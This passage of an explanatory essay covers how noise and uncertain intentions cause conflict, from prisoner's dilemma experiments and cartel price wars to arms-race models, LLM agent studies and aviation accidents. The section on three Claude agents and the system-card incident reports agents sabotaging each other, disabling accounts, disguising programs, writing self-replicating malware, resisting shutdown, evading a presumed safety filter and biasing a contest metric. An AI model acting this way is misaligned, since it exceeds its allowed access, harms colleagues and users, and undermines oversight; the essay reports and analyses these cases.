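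Contrition looks best in the table because a contrite agent that defects by mistake accepts one punishment without retaliating. But this works only if the agent knows that it did something wrong. Suppose A cooperates and B misreads this as a defection. B defects, believing that A deserves it. A knows it did nothing wrong, so it treats B's defection as unprovoked and punishes it. B saw A cooperate in the meantime and thought the matter was settled, so it treats A's punishment as unprovoked too. The feud resumes, with each agent convinced that the other started it. *Combination with anti-tit-for-tat remedies problems of tit-for-tat* (2016) points out that contrition requires public information about who is in good standing.

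More elaborate rules can do better, but they need more computation. *Reinforcement learning produces dominant strategies for the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma* describes a tournament in which noise reversed 5% of actions. The winner was DBS, a strategy designed to allow for noise, with a median score of 2.57 per turn. It took six times as long to run as the third-place strategy.

### How people deal with noise

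Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber (2012), in *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, tested how people handle this trade-off. They had 384 participants play repeated prisoner's dilemmas by computer. A player who cooperated lost 2 points and gave the partner 3, 4, 5 or 8 points, depending on the session. After each round, the game continued with probability 7/8. The computer reversed each move with a fixed probability. Players were told whether their own move had been reversed, but not whether their partner's had.

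The table covers the last four games of each session in which cooperation was worth 8 points to the partner. Leniency is the share of players who still cooperated right after their partner's first defection. Forgiveness is the share who returned to cooperation after starting to punish.

| Error rate | Cooperation | Leniency | Forgiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 78% | 42% | 19% |
| 1/16 | 82% | 77% | 47% |
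| 1/8 | 59% | 66% | 32% |

A moderate error rate did not reduce cooperation, probably because players made allowances for it. Many wrote afterwards that they had attributed their partner's first defection to error. The higher error rate reduced cooperation, which fell further, to 32%, when cooperating gave the partner only 3 points. With that payoff, constant defection is the only equilibrium.

Fudenberg and colleagues estimated which rules people were using from their sequences of moves. Tit-for-tat was uncommon in the noisy games where cooperation could be an equilibrium, and there was no sign of win-stay, lose-shift. The most common cooperative rules were to punish only after two or three defections. With the highest benefit and an error rate of 1/8, tit-for-two-tats would have earned 29.7 points per game against this mix of players, compared with 29.0 for tit-for-tat, 25.4 for win-stay,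 lose-shift and 21.0 for constant defection. About 23% of players nevertheless seemed to defect constantly, perhaps because people who never try cooperating don't find out that it earns more.

The danger of exploitation was small in this group. A player who defected in the first round and then followed tit-for-two-tats would have earned only 0.2% more than one who followed it from the start, and hardly anyone seems to have tried this. Errors can even protect a lenient player. Suppose a player cooperates until two consecutive rounds each contain a defection by either player, and then defects forever. An opponent could safely defect once against this rule if there were no errors, but when errors occur, the next slip may end cooperation for good. Fudenberg and colleagues calculate that with the highest benefit this rule is an equilibrium at error rates between about 3% and 28%, but not at zero.

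FORRT's *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, an entry in a register of replication studies, lists one successful replication, from 2016. The games lasted about eight rounds on average, so they provide little evidence about very long relationships. The players always saw the moves their partners had actually made, so the experiment tested mistakes in making moves rather than in reading them.

### Price wars without a culprit

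In these games, a better rule can remove most of the harm from errors. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a situation in which even agents that follow their rule perfectly must sometimes fight. Several firms have secretly agreed to limit output to keep the price high. Each firm can see the market price but not how much the others produce, so it cannot tell whether the price fell because somebody cheated or because demand was weak. The firms therefore cooperate until the price drops below a certain level, fight a price war for a fixed time, and then cooperate again.

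An example shows why the firms can't skip the price war. Suppose two firms earn the payoffs used above, averaged over good and bad months, so that each earns 3 if both hold back and 1 in a price war, and a firm that cheats alone earns 5. The price is low in 10% of months if both hold back and in 60% if one cheats. Each firm values next month's profit at 90% of this month's.

Cheating earns a firm an extra 2 now and raises the probability of a war next month by 0.5. A three-month war costs each firm 4.36 compared with continued cooperation, so the expected cost of cheating is 0.9 × 0.5 × 4.36 = 1.96, slightly less than the gain of 2. A four-month war costs 5.25, which raises the expected cost to 2.36. If every low price triggers a war, the war must therefore last at least four months to deter cheating.

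With this threat in place, neither firm ever cheats. Weak demand still produces a low price in one cooperative month out of ten, so the firms spend 4 months out of every 14 at war and earn 2.43 on average. Each can work out that the other did not cheat. But if they called off the war for that reason, cheating would go unpunished, and both would cheat and earn 1 each. The war is part of the equilibrium, so neither firm makes a mistake by fighting it.

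The firms could do better by fighting less often but for longer. Suppose a very low price occurs in 2% of months if both hold back and in 30% if one cheats. If only a very low price starts a war, the war must last six months to deter cheating. The firms then spend 11% of their time at war and earn 2.79. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti generalised this idea in 1986. In a passage quoted in the blog post *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), Pearce explains that milder punishment for a wider range of prices is usually less efficient, because the wider range is worse at distinguishing good behaviour from bad. Players who wait for a second defection before punishing do so for a similar reason.

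The argument depends on several assumptions:

- Each firm would gain by cheating if it went unpunished. Agents that value every outcome equally have no such temptation and need no wars.
- The firms can't check each other's output or find out later how strong demand was.
- They all see the same price, so they start and end the war together.
- They care enough about future profits, and cheating affects the price enough. With these payoffs, no war is long enough unless cheating more than doubles the chance of a low price.
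- They don't renegotiate. Once a war begins, both firms would gain by ending it early, and if they expected to do so, the threat would deter nobody.

The conflict is a loss only from the firms' point of view, since their customers benefit from the lower prices.

### When each agent has its own evidence

Economists call the firms' situation public monitoring, because everyone sees the same signal, even if it is unreliable. Under private monitoring, each agent sees its own signal and doesn't know what the others saw. Misread actions are a case of private monitoring, and they make punishment much harder to organise.

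Suppose A and B both cooperate, and each independently misreads the other's action 5% of the time. *Extortion under Uncertainty* (2014) describes the four possible combinations of what the two then believe they saw. Both see cooperation 90.25% of the time, only A sees a defection 4.75% of the time, only B sees one 4.75% of the time, and both see one 0.25% of the time. *Blackwell Equilibrium in Repeated Games* (2025) calls such signals conditionally independent, meaning that once the actions are known, one agent's signal gives no information about the other's.

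If A sees a defection but is confident that B is following the rule, A should conclude that it has misread the action. There is a 95% chance that B saw nothing wrong and is about to cooperate. If both follow tit-for-tat and A punishes, A will probably earn 5 and then 0 when B retaliates, compared with 3 and 3 if A cooperates. A patient agent therefore does better to ignore what it saw. But if both agents always ignore apparent defections, each can defect without being punished.

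A public signal avoids this problem. When the price falls, each firm knows that the other is about to start a war. A firm that held back would earn 0 instead of 1, so both have reason to carry out the punishment. Sales can also serve as the public signal, as in Harrington and Skrzypacz's (2007) study of collusion in markets where prices are private but everyone can see how much each firm sells.

Agents can sometimes make private evidence public by reporting it. In *Talk, Judge, Cooperate* (2026), members of a community decide whether to give up an amount c so that another member gains b, and the recipient then tells everyone what the donor did. The paper proves that cooperation can be an equilibrium if agents value the next round at least c/b as much as the present one. If the donor gives up 1 and the recipient gains 4, for example, agents must value the next round at least a quarter as much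 as the present one. Universal defection is also an equilibrium, and the proof doesn't show which equilibrium agents will reach.

### Language models in repeated games

Noise also makes cooperation less successful among strategies that language models write. In *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems*, Zúñiga Bolívar (2026) used three styles of prompt to ask GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro for aggressive, cooperative and neutral strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The strategies played 1,000-round matches with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, and in some matches noise reversed 10% of the actions. He then simulated populations of twelve agents, four of each attitude, in which more successful attitudes tended to spread until one had taken over.

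Without noise, the aggressive attitude took over in 2% to 27% of runs, depending on the model and the prompt. With noise, it took over in 14% to 40%, and its share rose in all twelve combinations of model and prompt. If all attitudes were equally successful, each would take over in a third of runs. Even with noise, the aggressive attitude exceeded that share in only three combinations, so noise usually reduced its disadvantage without giving it an advantage.

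The study repeats the method of *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate* (2025), by Willis and colleagues. That paper's figures for ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also show more aggressive takeovers with noise in all six combinations. Claude Sonnet 4.6 seemed less sensitive to noise than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the difference was not statistically significant. Both studies tested strategies fixed in advance, so they don't show how a model would react to an apparent defection during a game.

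*Competition and Cooperation of LLM Agents in Games* (2026) tested such a reaction in a game where two firms choose how much to produce. From the profit formula, the two would earn the most together by producing 3.75 each, while the equilibrium of a single round is 5 each. In round 6, the experimenters made one firm produce 5.625, the most profitable way to cheat. The language model running the other firm raised its output to 5. When the experimenters cut the first firm's output to 2.5 in the next round, the model returned to 3.75. One conciliatory move was enough to restore cooperation here, but this was a single demonstration, and both sides could see what the other produced.

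Other work suggests that recovery is often harder. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) cites several earlier studies in which language models, like people, struggled to restore trust after a betrayal. A longer memory may not help. *The Memory Curse* (2026) varied how many past rounds agents could see, from none to 80, and argues that longer recall weakens their intention to cooperate. People in the experiment by Fudenberg and colleagues, by contrast, used their memory of earlier rounds to be more lenient. But at an error rate of 5%, an 80-round record contains about four accidental defections by each side, and an agent that doubts the other's aims may count them all as deliberate.

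## Uncertainty about intentions: how parties that prefer peace come to fight

Tit-for-tat players can start a feud because one of them misreads what the other did. But a party can also see an action clearly and not know the reason for it. A government may be able to count every warship its neighbour builds without knowing whether the neighbour plans to use them to protect its trade or to invade. Such incomplete information can lead to conflict even between parties that both prefer peace.

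### Defensive steps that look like threats

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gave this problem its standard formulation. The security dilemma is that much of what a state does to make itself safer makes other states less safe. Within a country, people can usually protect themselves without alarming their neighbors, for example by putting bars on their windows. But a navy strong enough to keep a country's shipping lanes open can also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

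Britain had such a navy before the First World War. When Germany started to build a powerful fleet, the British Foreign Secretary, Sir Edward Grey, told the king that a superior German fleet would let the German army conquer Britain, whereas no naval victory could bring Britain any nearer to Berlin. Jervis agrees with the British that Germany built its fleet against them, but adds that their navy already threatened German colonies and trade, whatever Britain intended.

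Jervis compares the position of such states to the stag hunt. Each likes mutual disarmament best and most fears being the only one without arms. A hunter may worry that his companion doesn't understand the situation, or won't be able to resist a passing hare. If he says so, his companion has more reason to expect him to abandon the hunt, and therefore to leave first. States also have to worry about future leaders, because a neighbour's government may have good intentions today but can't bind whoever is in power in ten years.

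According to Jervis, the strongest pressure comes from how much a party would lose if it were exploited. A starving hunter may take the hare even if he trusts his companions. After the Napoleonic Wars, Britain was protected by the sea and could wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions. Austria was surrounded by strong powers and could not wait, so it claimed a right to interfere in its neighbours' internal affairs. Jervis adds that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack, and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. A fortress can't cross a border, so a state that builds one instead of tanks gives its neighbours some evidence of its aims.

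In the spiral model, each side's precautions alarm the other, whose response then seems to confirm the first side's fears. *The Security Dilemma Revisited* describes the security dilemma as the rational foundation for this model. But as Baliga and Sjöström (2004) note in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, Jervis attributed the spiral partly to the parties' failure to understand it. He quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about rival railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. It compared the outcomes if only Britain built a railway, if only Russia did, and if both did, but left out the possibility that neither would.

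Kydd (1997), in *Game Theory and the Spiral Model*, showed that a military build-up can rationally provoke fear even if nobody is biased. Imagine a government that thinks there is a 10% chance that its neighbour is aggressive. Aggressive neighbours always build up their forces, and peaceful ones do so half the time as a precaution. If the government sees a build-up, the probability that the neighbour is aggressive becomes

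0.1 / (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.5) = 18%.

If peaceful neighbours built up their forces only a tenth of the time, the figure would be 53%. A build-up is therefore more alarming when peaceful states rarely build up. For the same reason, restraint is reassuring. Kydd also examines when peaceful states can safely use restraint to calm the other side, since a state that fears attack may find it too dangerous.

### How a 5% chance of aggression can make everyone arm

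In Schelling's example, a householder takes a gun downstairs at night and meets an armed burglar. Both would prefer the burglar to leave quietly, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to, or because he thinks the other thinks that he is. Baliga and Sjöström applied this reasoning to a model of an arms race and found that a very small chance of real aggression can start the race.

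Two countries decide at the same moment whether to arm. The table gives country A's payoffs, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic simple.

| | B arms | B stays unarmed |
|---|---|---|
| **A arms** | −c | 0.05 − c |
| **A stays unarmed** | −1 | 0 |

Country A loses 1 if it is caught unarmed and gains 0.05 from being the only one to arm. Its cost of arming, c, includes political and moral costs as well as money, so only A knows it. The value of c is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Country B has the same payoffs and its own private cost, drawn independently.

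A country will arm against an opponent that is certain to stay unarmed only if its cost is below 0.05, which is true of 5% of countries. So in about 90% of pairs, both countries like mutual disarmament best. If they knew this about each other, they would be in a stag hunt and could both stay unarmed.

Now suppose A believes that B will arm with probability q. On average, A gets 0.05(1 − q) − c if it arms and −q if it does not. It does better to arm if c is below 0.05 + 0.95q. Since costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, this is also the probability that A arms:

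q′ = 0.05 + 0.95q.

If A assumes that B will stay unarmed, the formula gives 5%. But B can work this out too. A country with a cost of 0.07 would not arm against a peaceful opponent, but a 5% chance of being caught unarmed is enough to make it arm. When such countries arm as well, the probability rises to 9.75%, which leads countries with slightly higher costs to arm. After n rounds of this reasoning, the probability is 1 − 0.95ⁿ.

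| Rounds of reasoning | Probability of arming |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% |
| 14 | 51% |
| 45 | 90% |
| No limit | 100% |

The formula leaves q unchanged only when q is 1, so in the only equilibrium every country arms. Each then loses an average of 0.5 by buying weapons that give it no advantage, and each is right to expect the other to arm. A smaller temptation doesn't prevent this. If a country gained only 0.001 by arming when the other didn't, one country in a thousand would be aggressive and the chain would have many more steps, but it would still end with every country arming.

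The rounds in the table are steps of reasoning that both countries complete before either acts. Real governments may not reason that far. If both stopped after three rounds, each would arm with a probability of only 14%. As in the electronic mail game, parties who reason less thoroughly may do better.

The result is also sensitive to the range of costs. If costs run from 0 to 1.1 instead of from 0 to 1, the formula becomes

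q′ = (0.05 + 0.95q) / 1.1,

and the probability of arming settles at one third. With an upper limit of 1.01 it settles at five sixths. In the wider range, about 9% of countries have costs above 1 and would stay unarmed even if they were certain that the other side would arm. Because every country knows that its opponent may be one of these, each step in the chain adds less fear than before.

Baliga and Sjöström give a general test, the multiplier condition. Let F(c) be the share of countries whose cost of arming is c or less, and let d be the loss from being caught unarmed. If F(c) × d is at least c for every possible cost, everyone arms, however small the gain from arming alone. If the condition fails and that gain is small enough, there is also an equilibrium in which some countries stay unarmed. The model assumes that every possible cost is below d, and the first example above is the limiting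 case, where the condition only just holds.

The condition can also fail because few countries have costs in the middle of the range. Suppose 5% of countries have costs below 0.05 and the rest have costs between 0.5 and 1. The aggressive 5% arm, which would persuade any country with a cost between 0.05 and 0.0975 to arm too, but no country has a cost in that range. Arming can then stop at 5%, although in another equilibrium everyone arms. Kydd's model has only "greedy" states and "security seekers". Baliga and Sjöström note that in his model, security seekers have no reason to arm if greedy states are rare enough. Whether a slight fear spreads thus depends on how gradually countries differ, which a government would find very hard to measure.

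The chain needs uncertainty on both sides. If B's cost were common knowledge, then about 90% of the time it would be above 0.0975 and B could stay unarmed. A could too, unless it was one of the aggressive 5%. Knowing one country's motives would therefore prevent most arms races. But B must prove its motives to A, and A must know that B has done so.

### The same reasoning in global games

Carlsson and van Damme (1993), in *Global Games and Equilibrium Selection*, studied a similar chain of reasoning in games where each player observes the payoffs with a small error. In the stag hunt described earlier, hunting stag together earned each hunter 4, hunting stag alone earned 0, and a hare was worth 3. Suppose each hunter has only his own slightly inaccurate estimate of what a hare is worth.

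A hunter who is sure that a hare is worth more than 4 will hunt hare whatever the other hunter does. One who estimates its value at just under 4 knows that the other may have a higher estimate and be hunting hare, so he hunts hare too. The same reasoning then leads a hunter with a slightly lower estimate to hunt hare, and so on downwards. Similar reasoning works upwards from hares worth less than nothing, which no one would hunt, and leads hunters with slightly higher estimates not to hunt hare either.

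The two chains meet at 2. A hunter who estimates a hare's value at exactly 2 thinks the other is equally likely to have made a higher or a lower estimate. Hunting stag is then worth ½ × 4 = 2 to him, the same as a hare. So if the errors in their estimates are small, both hunt hare whenever a hare is worth clearly more than 2. At a value of 3 they choose hare, the risk-dominant option, even though hunting stag together would earn both more.

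In a global game, the players have almost the same information about a shared situation, and slight differences in what they see start the chain. In the arms race, each country's cost is independent of the other's, and the chain needs wide variation in costs. Baliga and Sjöström cite a result by Morris and Shin that either feature can leave only one equilibrium. A precise enough public announcement about the shared situation can make the better equilibrium possible again in a global game, but no such announcement is available in the arms race, where each country is uncertain about the other's private motives.

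### When talking helps

Without a court to enforce it, an arms control treaty is cheap talk, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and do not bind the sender. Even a country that plans to arm has reason to call itself peaceful. Baliga and Sjöström prove that one simple plan fails. If countries with low arming costs were supposed to admit it and the others were supposed to call themselves peaceful, an arms race would follow whatever anyone said.

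A more complicated plan does work. Suppose the costs of arming are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5, and a country caught unarmed still loses 1. Arming alone gains a country slightly less than 0.006, so 1.2% of countries are aggressive. Everyone arms if the countries can't talk. But if each country first says "dove" or "hawk", the following behaviour is an equilibrium.

| Type of country | Cost of arming | Share | Message | What it does next |
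|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very tough | Below 0.0375 | 7.5% | Dove | Arms |
| Fairly tough | 0.0375 to 0.1 | 12.5% | Hawk | Arms unless the other also said "hawk" |
| Normal | Above 0.1 | 80% | Dove | Arms only if the other said "hawk" |

A very tough country says "dove" because 80% of opponents will then stay unarmed, compared with 12.5% if it says "hawk". A normal country says "dove" because "hawk" would draw it into an arms race with 87.5% of opponents. To avoid this, it accepts a 7.5% risk of being caught unarmed. A fairly tough country says "hawk" because it then knows for certain whether its opponent will arm. It doesn't want to risk being caught unarmed, since arming costs it little, but it also doesn't want to pay for weapons against an unarmed opponent.

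Under this plan, both countries stay unarmed 66% of the time. If only about one country in 1,500 is aggressive, this rises to 90%, and Baliga and Sjöström prove that it approaches 100% as the gain from arming alone approaches zero. But in the first example, where aggression is more common and 5% of countries would arm against a peaceful opponent, a plan of the same form keeps both unarmed only about 45% of the time.

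Any plan that prevents even some arms races will sometimes leave a peaceful country unarmed against an aggressive one that has armed, because an aggressive country never gains by revealing itself. The same game also has worse equilibria, including one in which the countries ignore each other's messages and all arm. Talk therefore helps only if the countries already agree on what the messages mean and how to respond to them.

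Baliga and Sjöström match the three kinds of country to historical cases. Churchill sincerely proposed a "naval holiday" for 1913, but Germany took a hawkish position and the naval race continued. In 1935, Hitler signed an agreement limiting his fleet to 35% of Britain's, with no intention of keeping it. The test ban treaty of 1963 may have been sincere on both sides. Reagan called the Soviet Union an "evil empire" and later concluded successful arms control talks with it. They chose these cases to illustrate the theory, so the cases don't test it. They also warn that talk is useless if attacking first brings a large advantage, because the game is then probably a prisoner's dilemma.

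### When each side gains by misleading the other

Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives another reason to doubt what governments say. Both sides lose lives and resources in a war, so there is normally some settlement that both would prefer to fighting. Fearon argued that they may still fail to reach it if each has private information about its own strength or resolve and can gain by misrepresenting that information.

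Suppose two countries, A and B, dispute territory worth 100, and each has an even chance of winning it in a war. War would cost A 10. It would cost B 10 if B is resolute and 40 if it isn't, and A thinks the two are equally likely. Going to war is worth 40 to A, 40 to a resolute B and 10 to an irresolute B. If A demands 60 and leaves 40, B accepts either way. If A demands 90 and leaves 10, an irresolute B accepts but a resolute one fights. The larger demand earns A ½ × 90 + ½ × 40 = 65 on average, while the smaller one earns it a certain 60. A therefore demands 90, and half the time there is a war, even though both sides would have done better by dividing the territory 55 to 45 than by fighting.

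A resolute B could try to prevent the war by telling A that it is resolute. But an irresolute B would say the same, because its share would rise from 10 to 40 if A believed it. A therefore has no reason to believe the claim. In the arms race, by contrast, fairly tough countries are willing to give up the appearance of peacefulness to find out what the other side will do. An irresolute B in the territorial dispute has no similar motive to be honest. The two results are compatible and suggest that talk works only where at least some of those who could benefit from lying have a stronger interest in coordinating.

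Fearon also described wars that occur because the parties can't commit to keeping a settlement. Jervis saw the same problem in governments that cannot bind their successors. Better information about present intentions doesn't solve it, because a country may correctly believe that its neighbour is sincere today and still fear what that neighbour will do when it is stronger.

### Three AI agents and one backend

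In an experiment published in August 2026, Anthropic placed three copies of the same Claude model in a situation where each could easily mistake the others' intentions. Each copy had to translate the same Python backend, the part of a web service that runs on a server, into a different language. The languages were Go, Rust and TypeScript, according to TechRadar's *Why are 'paranoid' Claude agents launching a turf war*. Each copy had its own virtual machine, but the backend was on a fourth machine that all three could change. At first, no copy knew that the others existed. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model.

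An agent that installed its own version of the service would displace another agent's version, and the other agent might see only that its work had disappeared. With every model tested, the copies quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They began to sabotage each other's work and protect their own by disabling one another's accounts, repeatedly shutting down competing programs, and disguising their own programs as harmless ones or as another agent's. Anthropic describes some of what they wrote as self-replicating malware.

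Some of these measures closely resemble the warships in the security dilemma. An agent that runs a program to restore its own version whenever somebody replaces it can regard the program as protection, while an agent trying to install a different version sees it as a continuing attack.

Anthropic sorted the episodes into four outcomes: one agent won by force, usually by cutting off the others' access to the server; all but one of the agents gave up; all of them agreed to a truce; or the fight was still going on after four hours. Copies of Mythos 5 reached a truce in 98% of episodes. Most episodes with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or remained unsettled. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models ended within two hours.

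The 98% figure does not mean that the Mythos 5 agents refrained from force. In some episodes with both Mythos models, one agent locked the others out, but later restored their access and agreed to a truce. Anthropic notes that more capable models can also take forceful action more quickly. In one episode, a copy of Mythos Preview considered revoking its rivals' access and recognised that this was "potentially harmful to real colleagues", but weighed that against an endless fight that would leave the service unusable.

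The agents that made peace generally did so after recognising that the others had conflicting instructions and weren't hostile. In many of these episodes they left written apologies, removed their harmful code, explained the conflict and asked a human to step in. A copy of Opus 4.8 wrote that its peers had "behaved with integrity" and that it had behaved badly itself. These episodes are good evidence that mistaken beliefs about intentions helped keep the fighting going.

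It doesn't establish how much of the fighting those beliefs caused. Each agent was told to move the same backend to a different language, so they could not all fully carry out their instructions. Even with complete information, at least two of them would have had to fail or compromise, unlike the two maintenance programs in the restart game. An experimenter could separate the effects of ignorance and opposed goals by telling only some groups about all three instructions at the start, then comparing how often the informed and uninformed groups fought. Anthropic reports no such comparison.

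The security specialists TechRadar asked about the experiment also disagreed about the cause. Seemant Sehgal of BreachLock considered conflict a foreseeable result of giving autonomous systems competing objectives and the means to act on them. Jeremiah Fowler of Black Hills Information Security said that two agents could cause a security incident simply because neither understood the other's intent or authority. Sehgal's explanation fits the instructions the agents received, while Fowler's fits what happened when the agents worked out why their work kept disappearing. Neither specialist had evidence beyond what Anthropic had published.

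The goals were more compatible than the literal instructions. Someone who asks for a backend in Rust presumably doesn't want an agent to disable a colleague's account to get it, and would rather answer a question first. An agent that stopped and asked might therefore have served its user better than one that won the conflict. Anthropic makes a similar point about ambiguous tasks, but acknowledges that this is in tension with wanting agents to overcome obstacles without supervision.

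A truce can also fail the users, because the agents may settle among themselves a question that the users should decide. In several episodes, copies of Mythos 5 agreed to hold a contest in which the fastest version would win. In one, the Rust agent looked for performance measures that would appear neutral but favour Rust, and reminded itself to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents accepted the result and handed over the backend, which ended the conflict but meant abandoning what their users had asked for.

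Anthropic says that behaviour it had seen in real-world deployment inspired the experiment, but does not name the case. It may be one described in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, a report on the models' testing published in June, but Anthropic has not confirmed this. According to the *System Card*, a fault in the software that launched the agents sometimes put several copies of Mythos 5, all working on maths problems, in the same directory. There they shared files, tools and a limit on how often they could call a service. Many shut down the agents they were sharing with and tried to avoid being shut down themselves. Some launched decoys or gave their own programs misleading names.

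Compared with the experiment, this incident is closer to a conflict between parties that would rather be left in peace. Nothing in the description suggests that one agent's success on its maths problem prevented another from solving its own, although the agents did compete for the limited service. Some of them wrongly assumed that a safety filter was reading their reasoning and shutting them down for using certain words, so they changed their vocabulary, which could not protect them from the other agents. However, the *System Card* reports only one such incident, and it is not known how often agents in the same position carried on with their work.

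Anderson expects that more aggressive training could make agents so intent on their tasks that smaller and smaller mistakes lead to conflict, even in settings meant to be cooperative. Launching several agents in one directory is one such mistake. Giving each maths agent its own directory would have removed much of the cause, but the three agents with different target languages needed someone to decide which language the backend should use.

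## Accidents among well-intentioned people and programs

The record of conflicts among AI agents is still short, and most of it comes from the companies that built the agents. Investigators have examined some accidents among people and ordinary programs more closely, often using flight recorders, radio recordings or sworn testimony. For each case, this section considers who acted, what each party knew at the time, how the actions combined, whether a more careful individual would have prevented the harm, and what changed afterwards.

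### Two helicopters that nobody mentioned

On 14 April 1994, two US Air Force F-15 fighters shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq, killing all 26 people aboard. All four aircraft belonged to Operation Provide Comfort, an international mission that protected Kurdish refugees and kept Iraqi aircraft out of the area. An AWACS, a radar aircraft with a crew of controllers, was supposed to track and warn all four. The GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, later reviewed the Air Force's investigation. According to its report, *Operation Provide Comfort* (1997), the AWACS crew knew the helicopters were in the area, but the fighter pilots did not.

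The helicopters had reported to the AWACS when they entered the zone at 09:21, and again at 09:54 after a stop in the town of Zakhu. Aviation Safety Network's *Wikibase Occurrence # 77656* records that the fighters reported their entry at 10:20 to a different controller on a different frequency, so neither pair of aircraft could hear the other.

In *The Analysis of a Friendly Fire Accident*, Leveson, Allen and Storey trace several of these gaps to decisions that made sense to the people who made them. A standing order barred allied aircraft from entering the zone before fighters had searched it. The helicopters had an official exception because they flew to Zakhu so often, but nobody had told the fighter pilots. The helicopters also stayed on the frequency for aircraft en route because their radios lacked the fighters' anti-jamming system, and the mission's commander testified that he had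 understood this to be a safety measure. The fighters could have talked to them by switching that system off. They had orders to do so for several other types of aircraft, but not for Black Hawks.

Two minutes after entering the zone, the lead fighter pilot picked up something low and slow on his radar. He queried its electronic identification and got no lasting friendly reply. When he reported the contact, an AWACS controller said he had no radar contact there, because the helicopters' signal had faded among the mountains. When the pilot called again, the controller confirmed a contact but did not say that it might be friendly. The pilot then flew past the helicopters and mistook them for Hinds, a Russian type that Iraq used. They were Black Hawks with extra fuel tanks on their sides, which none of his training photographs showed.

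The lead pilot asked his wingman to confirm. The wingman answered "tally two", which the lead pilot took as agreement. The wingman later testified that he had meant only that he could see two helicopters.

The lead pilot seemed to have made several independent checks, but each depended on someone else speaking up. *1994 Black Hawk shootdown incident*, an online encyclopedia article, reports that investigators asked the AWACS crew who was responsible for tracking the helicopters. One officer said he honestly didn't know, and another answered, "No one is responsible."

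Snook's book *Friendly Fire* (2000) explains how the units' procedures had grown apart, a process he calls practical drift. The operation began in 1991 with written rules for everyone. Over the next three years, crews from separate services came and went, and each unit adapted the rules to its own daily work, in which it seldom depended on the others. These changes were practical and usually harmless, but nobody had the job of comparing them, and each unit still assumed that the others followed the original rules. When the fighter and helicopter crews had to depend on each other, their expectations no longer matched.

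The individuals still bear some responsibility. The lead pilot could have flown past a second time, and the wingman could have said he wasn't sure. The pilots were also supposed to report unidentified aircraft to the Airborne Command Element, an officer aboard the AWACS. The air component's director of operations had reminded fighter pilots of this requirement about a week earlier. The Air Force's report cited a commander's testimony that this officer had no power to stop an attack, but GAO found that he did. In an earlier incident, an Airborne Command Element who feared a trap had told F-15 pilots to break off an intercept, and they had at first ignored the order.

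Officials of the operation told GAO that they saw no reason for the hurry and that discipline among the F-15 pilots had been poor. According to Leveson and colleagues, the task force's commander thought the pilots hurried partly because other fighters would soon arrive and might get the credit for shooting down an enemy. If he was right, the pilots did not have quite the same goal as everyone else in the operation.

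The shootdown therefore resulted from both dispersed information and individual error, and correcting either would probably have prevented it. The armed forces tried to correct both, making hundreds of changes that included listing Black Hawk flight times in the daily orders, fitting the helicopters with new radios and improving training in aircraft recognition. Military investigators also examined the conduct of 14 officers. A court-martial acquitted one, ten received letters of reprimand, admonition or counselling, and the other three faced no action.

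### Two orders for one crew

On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner bound for Barcelona and a Boeing cargo plane bound for Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany, killing all 71 people aboard. Both had been flying at about 36,000 feet under the control of the air traffic centre in Zurich. The German accident investigation bureau (BFU) reconstructs what happened almost second by second in its *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004).

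Both aircraft carried TCAS, a system meant as a last defence against collisions. It tracks nearby aircraft by radio and first warns the crew about them. If the danger persists, the units on the two aircraft coordinate so that one tells its crew to climb and the other tells its crew to descend. TCAS does not depend on equipment on the ground, so it still works when ground control fails. But it did not show the controller what it had advised.

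| Time (UTC) | Controller | Tupolev | Boeing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21:34:42 | Busy with another aircraft | TCAS warns of traffic | TCAS warns of traffic |
| 21:34:49 | Tells the Tupolev to descend | Commander orders a descent | Level |
| 21:34:56 | Finishing his instruction | TCAS advises a climb as the descent begins | TCAS advises a descent, and the pilot obeys |
| 21:35:03 | Repeats the instruction | Crew acknowledges it and keeps descending | Descending |
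| 21:35:19 | Misses the Boeing's report | Descending | Crew reports a "TCAS descent" |
| 21:35:24 | Busy with another aircraft | TCAS advises a steeper climb | Descending |
| 21:35:32 | | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet |

The controller didn't know that TCAS had contradicted him. The Boeing's pilot was alone at the controls for the first part of the descent, while his copilot was returning from the lavatory, and the controller and the Tupolev's crew were using the frequency he needed to report it. When the Boeing's crew did report, both pilots spoke at once, another aircraft was calling on the controller's second frequency, and the controller thought he had already solved the problem.

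If the two flight paths are otherwise held fixed, only one combination of the crews' choices leads to a collision.

| | Boeing follows TCAS and descends | Boeing stays level |
|---|---|---|
| **Tupolev follows the controller and descends** | Collision | Tupolev passes about 1,100 feet below |
| **Tupolev follows TCAS and climbs** | Tupolev passes more than 1,100 feet above | Tupolev passes above |

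The collision could not have happened if both crews had given TCAS priority, or if both had waited for the controller. The written rules did not clearly tell them which to do. One passage in the Tupolev's manual prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS instruction, but another called air traffic control the basic means of avoiding collisions and described TCAS as an aid for crews that had lost contact with controllers. The rules of ICAO, the United Nations aviation agency, were also ambiguous, and FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted them differently.

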